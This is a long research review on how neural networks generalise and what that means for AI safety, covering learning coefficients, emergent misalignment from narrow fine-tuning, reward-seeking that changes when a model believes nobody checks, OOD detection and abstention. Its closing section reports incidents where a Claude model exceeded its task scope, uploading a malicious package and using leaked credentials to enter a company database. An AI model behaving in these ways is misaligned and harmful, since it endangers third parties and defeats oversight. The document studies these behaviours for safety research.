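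The example also shows that a low coefficient is not always a good sign. The first distribution gives the lower λ because its data do not constrain w₂. The λ/n law holds, but it predicts error only on inputs where y is still 0.

In the red-pixel example, if each function either fits the data or does not, more photographs with a red pixel never change the odds between x and x XOR y. Singular learning theory adds that the odds can change when a network outputs probabilities, because it has to represent its function more precisely as data accumulate. Between two solutions with equal loss, the posterior odds change in proportion to n, the number of photographs, raised to the difference in λ. If the difference is 2, going from 1,000 to 10,000 photographs multiplies the odds in favour of the function with the lower λ by 100. That function may not be the intended one.

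*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about AI alignment on the fact that networks with equal training performance can work differently and therefore generalise differently. Levine's example is a game-playing agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. It learned to move right, and ignored the coin when someone moved it. Levine poses a simplified version as an open problem: how likely is a network to learn "move right" if the coin's position varies in a small share of training episodes? For linear models, a theorem shows that the input encoding of the scene determines the outcome. For ordinary networks, the question is open even with two hidden units.

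### Susceptibilities

If the training data shape the region around a solution, changing the data should change the solution's internal structure in predictable ways. *Structural Inference* (Baker et al., 2025) introduced a measure of this effect, called susceptibility.

Choose one component of a network, such as an attention head, and sample its weights near their trained values while keeping the other weights fixed. The average rise in loss shows how tightly the data constrain that component. The component's susceptibility to a training example is the rate at which this average changes when the example gets slightly more weight in the data. It can be calculated without retraining, because it equals

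−Cov(rise in average loss, loss on the example − average loss),

with the covariance taken over the sampled weights. If the weights that raise the average loss also do unusually badly on the example, extra weight on the example makes them less probable. The average rise then shrinks, and the susceptibility is negative.

These numbers form a matrix when collected for many components and examples. In the three-million-parameter language model, the matrix's main patterns separated the induction heads from heads that handle common word sequences. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 word fragments in Pythia-14M. The fragments formed clusters that matched hundreds of patterns in text, including sentence endings, mathematical notation and code.

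### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards. For small changes,

change in structure = susceptibility matrix × change in data,

so one can choose a change in structure and solve for the data that should produce it.

They first used this to control the induction circuit. They retrained the small language model with different weights on the fragments most closely tied to the circuit, mainly repetitions of earlier phrases. The circuit almost never formed when the weight was zero, and it formed earlier when the weight was doubled or quadrupled. Models trained with quadruple weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The result is not very surprising, since training with zero weight does not reward predicting these repetitions.

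Their second experiment tested OOD generalisation by training transformers to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could fit all the data either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. On the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting is always right, while one that only counts is always wrong. Over 100 training runs, accuracy on these strings averaged 31.0 per cent, with most networks counting and some checking the nesting.

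Wang and Murfet looked for training strings with very different susceptibilities in the two kinds of network, and generated more like them. Both rules give all the added strings the same label.

| Added training strings | Intended effect | Measured effect on LLCs | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.0% |
| Correctly nested apart from two extra closing brackets | Raise the LLC of nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
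| Nearly equal counts, mostly in the wrong order | Raise the LLC of counting | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 49.7% |

In both cases the networks moved towards the solution whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. The second intervention worked, but not in the way the researchers had intended, possibly because the change in the data was too large for a formula about small changes. They regard the results as evidence that SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior. The first result may have a simpler explanation. Rejecting a string with only two surplus brackets requires accurate counting, so learning to reject such strings may simply teach networks to count.

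The experiment shows that examples on which two rules agree can determine which rule a network learns, and so how it treats strings that were in neither training set. To find those examples, Wang and Murfet needed 30 trained networks whose accuracy on the omitted strings they already knew. Researchers cannot yet use the method to choose between rules unless they know which rules a network might learn and have data on which those rules differ.

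## Why narrow training changes language models broadly

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task does not determine how it should behave on other tasks, just as the bracket data did not determine whether to count brackets or check their nesting. Fine-tuning often changes the model's behaviour much more broadly than fitting the training data requires. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned to behave badly in one domain also behaves badly in unrelated ones.

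### Insecure code and its side effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model GPT-4o on requests for Python code. In every example, the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. On the original tests, neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Whether the bad behaviour spreads beyond code therefore seems to depend on what writing the code implies about the assistant.

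The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that it was 20 per cent on eight questions the original researchers had selected for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Even so, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026).

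Replications have had mixed success. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores compared with secure code in all four models tested, two GPT and two Qwen. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues) instead used text such as bad medical advice, and all the models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned. The choice of training data probably explains much of the difference in results.

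The measurements are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when researchers scored identical answers with a different judge or threshold. Small differences in rates between studies are therefore weak evidence of real differences in misalignment.

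### A model that is harmful only about medicine

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving harmful answers only about medicine or by giving them about everything. Soligo and colleagues asked why models trained on such data do not learn only the narrower behaviour. In their early experiments, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

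Adding good advice on other subjects did not teach the model to give bad advice only on medicine. The model was still broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. At a dilution of one to twelve, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

The researchers therefore penalised changes in other domains directly. They trained the model to minimise

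loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence in other domains.

KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65 per cent of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general ones. With a weaker penalty, it could look just as harmless on general questions, but scaling up the learned change in its parameters made it broadly misaligned. The model had still learned the general rule, but too weakly to affect its answers before scaling.

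A network can thus represent the narrow rule, so a lack of capacity does not explain why ordinary fine-tuning misses it.

### Comparing the narrow and general solutions

The team trained pairs of narrow and general solutions in three forms. One was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal signals at one layer. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32; a higher rank allows a more complicated change. The team then compared the two solutions in each pair in three ways.

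**Training loss at equal norm.** The researchers multiplied all the learned parameters by different constants to vary the norm, which is the overall size of the learned change, and measured the loss on the medical data at each norm. The general solution lowered the loss more for a given norm. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's.

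**Robustness to perturbation.** The researchers replaced the learned parameters x with

√(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. The training loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three forms. If y has the same length as x, the formula leaves the norm unchanged, so the test avoids the simplest rescaling objection to sharpness measures.

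**Effect on predictions for pretraining text.** Soligo and colleagues also measured how much each solution changed the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data. The general solution changed them more at equal norm. This suggests that pretraining had produced a strong internal representation of harmful behaviour, which fine-tuning could use with only a small change to the weights.

Both kinds of explanation are consistent with these results. Under a Gaussian prior centred on the original model, a smaller parameter change has a higher prior probability, and resistance to noise suggests that the solution occupies a larger volume of parameter space. The difference in the lowest loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the general solution came from minimising the medical loss alone, while the narrow one also had to satisfy a penalty. If both runs found the best solution available,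 the narrow one could not have had the lower loss. The results on norm, noise and pretraining text do not follow from the experiment's design in this way.

When the researchers started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training, the model reverted to the general solution, both with the steering vector and with the LoRA adapters. The narrow solution is therefore probably not a minimum of the ordinary loss, and training leaves it simply by reducing the loss. If so, the reversion can be explained without assuming that training favours one of two equally good basins. Measuring the loss along the path would show whether there is a small barrier that SGD noise helped the model cross.

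### Is a conditional rule simply harder to represent?

One objection is that these findings may have little to do with misalignment, because the description-length account of shortcuts favours "be harmful" over "be harmful if the question is about medicine". The condition takes extra bits to describe and saves none, since every question in the training set is about medicine.

The difference in loss could arise because the narrow model sometimes fails to detect that a question is medical. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.6. The narrow model gives it 0.7 on the 95 per cent of medical questions it detects, but only 0.01 on the other 5 per cent. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.67. But the loss is the average of −ln p, which rises steeply as p approaches zero, so the narrow model's loss is also higher, at 0.57 compared with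 0.51 for the general model.

However, language models are good at classifying questions as medical or non-medical, and the condition could default to "yes" in doubtful cases. There is also direct evidence that models learn such conditions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20 per cent that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

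The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows the percentages of misaligned answers. The cue is an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data.

| Share of insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, with the cue | GPT-4.1, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

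Without the cue, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and below 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90 per cent insecure code.

Models can therefore learn a condition when the data contain exceptions to the broader rule, as the description-length account would suggest. The recipes fit the narrow rule "put poison in fish dishes", but the model instead behaved badly on a range of subjects whenever the conversation had to do with the sea. A conditionally misaligned model can look safe if it is tested only with general questions, which is also a reason for caution about the earlier attempts to dilute bad medical advice.

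The objection also doesn't explain why the short rule is "be harmful". "Be careless" and "give wrong answers" are equally short in English and would fit much of the data. How short a rule is for the model depends on the concepts it acquired in pretraining, just as "green" is simpler than "grue" only in some languages. Soligo and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes general misalignment easy to represent, but did no pretraining experiments to test this. Researchers could fine-tune models on a harmless habit in one domain, such as answering medical questions in rhyme, and measure how far it spreads. This would help to separate the effect of the length a condition adds to a rule from anything special about harm.

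### Shared directions across fine-tuning tasks

If pretraining makes broad misalignment an easy solution to learn, fine-tuning on different narrow tasks should lead to the same solution. To test this, Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average internal activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned answers, which gives a direction in activation space. Directions from models fine-tuned on different data had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing one model's direction from the activations of models fine-tuned on other data also reduced their misalignment.

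*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports relatively high cosine similarities between the weight changes from different narrow tasks. Models interpolated between two such fine-tunes were still coherent and broadly misaligned, which is a form of linear mode connectivity. The tasks therefore seem to lead to one connected region of parameter space rather than separate basins.

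However, fine-tuning can probably produce this behaviour in more than one way. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports a rank-1 adapter that caused emergent misalignment even though the direction it learned had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the main misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two ways of blocking a small set of directions during fine-tuning. Blocking them in the activations eliminated misaligned answers but also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Blocking them in the weight updates left the misalignment rate almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent compared with 26.7 per cent without the block. The two interventions used different sets of trainable weights, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, weight updates evidently do not always have to follow a direction that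 many fine-tunes share.

### Twenty-nine learning schedules

Another way to look for a narrow solution is to change how training moves through the landscape. In the ICML workshop paper *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They used 29 schedules to vary the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, over the course of each run. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, others restarted it, and others raised and lowered it repeatedly.

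The researchers compared every pair of runs to find cases where the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score on unrelated questions. They measured success by the largest such advantage. With only 24 test questions, it was 16 to 17 points out of 100, but most of that was sampling error. With 320 questions, it fell to 1.5 points for alignment and 2.1 for harmlessness. On these 320 questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score across runs was 0.84, so runs that fitted the bad advice better tended to behave worse elsewhere.

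No schedule produced low training loss without broad misalignment. However, the researchers tested only one model on one dataset and did not measure sharpness, and they note that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum. The experiment shows only that varying the optimiser in this way did not find a narrow solution. Such solutions can exist, as Soligo and colleagues showed with their penalised models.

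Stopping training early looks more promising. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning on insecure code. In the runs that led to misalignment, the last copy without a statistically significant decline in alignment had, on average, already acquired 93 per cent of the ability to write insecure code. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after eight of its 40 steps. This may be consistent with the previous result, because the training loss can keep falling after a model has almost mastered the task. In both studies, misalignment may have grown as the model fitted the last details of the data.

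This late onset doesn't fit well with a simple version of the simplicity argument, under which the network should learn the general rule before any more specific one. The general change may begin early but be too small to detect by scoring the early copies' answers. Measuring the misalignment direction in those copies could settle this.

The effects of fine-tuning also spread unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the internal representations of test questions in directions similar to those for training questions. The directions were more similar when the test and training questions' representations had overlapped more before fine-tuning. At one middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in similarity, compared with 3 per cent for overlap with random directions. Here, questions are therefore out of distribution to different degrees,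 depending partly on how the pretrained model represents them.

### Seeking reward as a general strategy

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Two models can earn the same scores even if one does what its developers intend and the other, a reward-seeker, does whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means scoring highly through actions the developers did not intend. For example, a reward-seeker may behave as intended on a programming test because it expects the grader to notice cheating, but it no longer has that reason when nobody is checking.

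The two models behave the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, like x and x XOR y in the red-pixel example. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

1. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite.
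2. They generated a second set with the two preferences exchanged.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
4. They measured how often each copy showed the behaviour. If it is more common when the grader is the one that rewards it, the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe both the grader's preference and the users'. If they covered only the grader's, a well-meaning model might infer that users want the same thing.

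They applied this to two stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking its promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke that promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
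|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model from late in training was therefore much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. In tests of neutral coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, it also tended to side with the grader more as the run went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacking increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

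The evidence for a trend comes from a single run, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce a measurable increase, and it is not yet clear which differences between the two models explain the different results.

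Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow with more training because tracking the grader works in many environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) provides a mathematical framework for how training makes some traits more common than others. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

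As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each successful use of a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.1, and there is enough compute for 200 uses. A skill that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.01, and reward-seeking starts at 0.000001. If all training takes place in one environment, both grow by the same factor, so reward-seeking remains 10,000 times rarer. With 20 environments, each local skill gets only ten uses and reaches about 0.026. Reward-seeking works in every environment, so it gets all 200 uses, reaches about 190 and dominates once the weights are rescaled to probabilities.

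More varied training should favour honest general skills as well as reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well across environments without being reward-seeking. Which strategy wins depends on how common each is at the start and how well it scores.

Varied training environments are usually recommended as a protection against spurious features, because a spurious feature fails in some of them. But pleasing the grader succeeds in every training environment, since the grader decides what counts as success. Invariant risk minimisation would therefore not rule it out. Adding environments helps only if some of them penalise what a reward-seeking model would do, and a model that correctly anticipates the grader will avoid those penalties.

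### Prediction and hindsight

The Bayesian and loss-landscape accounts did not predict emergent misalignment. Both can now describe it, because the general solution needs a smaller change to the parameters and withstands more noise than the narrow one. But Soligo and colleagues chose these measures after they knew which solution training tends to produce. They acknowledge that they have not validated the measures for prediction and that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis. The model's return from the narrow solution to the general one is closer to a real test, because the model could have stayed at the narrow solution.

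Shared directions are also consistent with a loss landscape that has one easily reached region of misaligned solutions. Neither the prior over random networks nor the usual measures of flatness could have identified that region in advance, because it depends on pretraining. A Bayesian account of fine-tuning would have to use the pretrained model as its prior, but researchers have measured the relevant probabilities only for much smaller networks with random parameters.

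None of the 29 schedules produced the narrow rule, which gives some support to the view that the optimiser's settings matter less than the prior. If the path through the loss landscape had determined which rule the model learned, at least one schedule might have produced the narrow one. The support is weak because schedules with the same learning rate often had very similar training curves.

The description-length account came closer to predicting the results of the experiments with mixed data, where models did learn conditions once the data contained exceptions. It did not predict that the condition would be the sea, or that behaviour would remain so broad when that condition was met. Predicting these details would have required measuring in advance how many examples the pretrained model needs to learn each candidate rule.

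Reward-seeking is different because people anticipated it. vigji traces the concept to essays by Cotra in 2022 and Carlsmith in 2023, well before the o3 measurements. But Cotra's and Carlsmith's arguments were about what training rewards, not the volume or flatness of solutions. The o3 results do not test the more specific prediction about varied training, because the later version had also had more training. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same compute, some on a few environments and some on many, and then change every copy's beliefs about the grader in the same way.

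## What the explanations imply for trusting a deployed model

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model rarely knows its prior over functions or its learning coefficient, but does have test results. Using those results to predict performance in real use requires an assumption about how the data there will differ from the test data. The other checks that developers can run also depend on an assumption about this shift.

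### What a clean test result supports

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 test cases drawn at random from some distribution. If its true failure rate on that distribution were 0.1 per cent, the chance of passing them all would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day.

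Dividing this bound by the weight ratio from the transfer theorem for sparse functions extends it to other distributions. If failures can be up to 100 times more common in use than in testing, the ratio is 0.01 and the bound becomes 0.1 per cent / 0.01 = 10 per cent.

| Weight ratio | Bound on failures in use after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
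| 0.1 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 3,000,000 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

The tests cannot reveal the ratio, because it concerns failures that did not occur in them. The calculation also assumes that the grader recognises every failure and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, though a reward-seeking model may behave differently.

A prior that favours simple functions justifies somewhat more confidence than the table does, but it gives no extra assurance that the model hasn't learned a short, wrong rule that happens to pass every test.

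### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once a model is in use, its operators have plenty of new inputs but few correct answers to compare with its outputs. They can still estimate its accuracy with a confidence threshold. On labelled test data, they choose the threshold so that the share of answers with confidence above it equals the model's accuracy. For example, if the model is right 90 per cent of the time, they might find that 90 per cent of its answers have a confidence above 0.7. If only 75 per cent of its answers to new inputs exceed 0.7, its estimated accuracy on those inputs is 75 per cent.

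Estimating a network's accuracy from its confidence assumes that the shift leaves the relation between confidence and correctness intact. A network that judges mangoes by their blue stickers breaks this assumption if the stickers no longer indicate good fruit in August. It remains as confident as it was in spring, so the estimate stays at 90 per cent even though the network is now picking bad fruit.

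Operators can also compare several models. When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 per cent of inputs, their average error rate is therefore at least 10 per cent. To estimate the error rate instead of only bounding it, operators need a further assumption, for example that agreement between models follows the same straight line as accuracy. They can then find the line from unlabelled data and use it to predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its known in-distribution accuracy. If the line has a slope of 1 and runs 0.5 below the diagonal on the probit scale, a model with 90 per cent in-distribution accuracy should score about 78 per cent on the new data.

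The estimate is unreliable where accuracies do not follow a line, as with the tissue images from a new hospital. It can also be far too high if the models share a shortcut, because they then agree on wrong answers.

In Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison, the earlier estimators missed the true accuracy by several points on average and usually overestimated it. They may be good enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but they are a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

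### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector flags inputs that seem unfamiliar so that a person can check them. Most detectors rely on a classifier trained only on the familiar classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that nothing in this training makes the classifier learn what is needed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Some detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training images. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

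min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where e(x) is the feature vector just before the network's last layer, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training features seldom vary. Other detectors flag inputs when the classifier is unsure which label to give.

High and low confidence can both mislead about whether an input resembles the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. The same network can be unsure about an ordinary photograph of a cat or dog if the photograph is ambiguous.

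Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped.

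The problem also affects networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Li and colleagues gave a linear classifier the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, along with labels showing which were which, which no detector has in advance. Even this classifier could not separate the harder sets cleanly. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding other kinds, so choosing them requires knowing the shift.

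Simplicity bias probably makes it harder to detect inputs unlike the training data, because a network that solves its task with a few simple features can discard the information that would have distinguished them.

A more accurate classifier does not guarantee better detection of unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared an architecture and a training set but differed in training method. Detection tended to improve with accuracy among networks up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.19 per cent, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compress the features and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. No detector was best for every network,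 so a developer who changes the training method has to test the detector again.

Even with a perfect OOD detector, a user would not know whether the model's answer is right. An image with a yellow pixel is out of distribution in the red-pixel example, but a network that computes x labels it correctly, so flagging it would waste someone's time. An input from a class the network has never seen should be flagged, because every available label is wrong. Current detectors help users decide when to trust a model only if the inputs it gets wrong also have unusual features or make its predictions uncertain.

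### Abstaining and asking for help

Some shifts create an ambiguity that no training method can resolve from the data. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a robot that learns to make coffee on an empty worktop and later finds a vase there. Nothing in its training data indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. A prior that treats anything absent from training as irrelevant, like the repaired prior for dead pixels, would lead the robot to ignore the vase and perhaps knock it over. Plaut proposes that an agent should instead notice that it is uncertain and ask for help or do something known to be safe.

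Plaut and collaborators tested this in CoinRun, the video game that Levine's coin example comes from. By the end of training, the agent collected the coin about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies on its way to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

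In the experiment, the agent could ask a mentor to take over for the rest of a level. Ensembles and detectors based on distance from the training data did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut suspects that moving a small yellow coin is a subtler shift than the detectors were designed to catch. With one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability. With the other, it asked at random at every step, so it asked more often in longer levels, which were often those where it had missed the coin. This second method worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

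The probabilities that language models assign to their answers are a more useful signal. In tests of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, chat models' probabilities did not match how often they were right, but correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities, especially in more capable models. If a model gives 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones, its probabilities are inaccurate, but it could avoid every wrong answer by abstaining below 0.85. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples, and a distribution shift can change it.

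Plaut and collaborators gave agents that use software tools an instruction to quit when an action might have bad consequences or the agent knew too little to act safely. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not test a general instruction to be careful, so the option to quit may not be what caused the improvement. The scores also came from another language model.

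Theorems about abstention make its assumptions explicit. Plaut and collaborators proved that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, and that what it has learned carries over to similar situations. A second theorem covers agents without a mentor, which venture only gradually into less familiar situations. It requires that the reward for acting never drops suddenly as situations become less familiar. A network that computes x XOR y violates this condition, because changing one pixel makes every answer wrong.

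### Do values generalise as well as skills?

An agent asks for help only if it is uncertain or is inclined to cooperate. People disagree about whether the simplicity bias that helps skills generalise to new settings also helps the intended values generalise.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a preference for simpler solutions may lead a model away from the intended behaviour. Even if the training data specify that behaviour perfectly, so that it has the lowest possible loss, internal model selection can make the posterior favour a simpler solution with slightly higher loss until there are enough examples. Human values include many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that respects most of them could easily be simpler than the values themselves. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot could increase this risk, because compression gives up some accuracy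 for lower complexity.

They present this as a possible mechanism, and it assumes that SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior. The experiment they cite in support also shows that the simpler solution can be the better one. Transformers trained on linear regression problems first approached a solution that generalised and was simpler, in that it had a lower local learning coefficient, and only later moved to one that memorised the training tasks.

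Another argument for pessimism is that ordinary feedback corrects an agent's skills more readily than its values. An agent with a mistaken belief about how a program works will see the program crash, which gives it a reason to correct the belief whatever its goals are. An agent that has learned to flatter people instead of informing them gets no such error message. Almost any task rewards competence, but rewarding the right values takes feedback designed for that purpose. If this is correct, an agent's mistakes in skill will tend to shrink after deployment while its mistakes in values remain.

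CoinRun is an uneven test of the view that skills generalise better than goals, though it seems to support it. The new levels had the same kinds of gaps and enemies as the training levels, so the agent's skills hardly had to generalise. Only the coin's position had changed, and nothing in training had distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the wall. Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models, although the tests of reward-seeking in o3 examined something similar.

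### Counting goals

Some pessimists use a counting argument. They reason that a model with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training so that it is deployed and can pursue that goal later. Since very few of these goals are the intended one, they conclude that training will probably produce a different one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Trained networks often generalise far better than a count like the one in the Boolean example suggests, because training does not choose uniformly among the functions that fit the training data.

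Known properties of the prior support this reply. Functions differ so widely in probability that the number of functions of some kind is a poor guide to their total probability. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe and a goal of K bits has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K). A million unintended goals of 60 bits each would together be about a million times less probable than the intended one, but a single unintended goal of 18 bits would be four times more probable.

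The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the dispute should be about whether a short, unintended goal fits the training data as well as the intended one. Such a goal would be a serious problem, whereas a long list of strange goals is weak evidence of danger. "Go right" is such a goal in CoinRun, and "do what the grader rewards" may be one for a language model. Refuting the counting argument therefore does not show that training favours the intended goal.

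The number of possible goals can also matter if, as goals get more complicated, their number grows as fast as the probability of each one falls. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this pattern for the functions of one network. Training data normally upset this balance by ruling out most of the complicated functions, but they cannot rule out goals that lead to the same behaviour in training.

Neither side can settle the matter yet, because researchers have not measured the relevant prior, which a fine-tuned assistant gets from pretraining on human writing. That writing often describes honesty and kindness, which may make the intended values easy to represent. It also describes villains and flatterers, and emergent misalignment suggests that models can adopt a broadly harmful character just as readily.

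A network also may not have a goal in the sense both arguments require. Plaut points out that an agent's "true internal goal" is not directly observable and may not be a coherent concept. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking whether good behaviour carries over from supervised to unsupervised situations, a question about distribution shift that they can test experimentally.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

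Several incidents in 2026 involved such a shift. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, a model had to find a secret piece of data on a practice network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that routinely inspect new packages. One system leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

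To test whether the evidence had really been so unclear, Anthropic showed each piece on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged signs of a real system in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

The researchers then restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and added clues that the target was real. With the clues, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45 per cent of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90 per cent of runs when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier.

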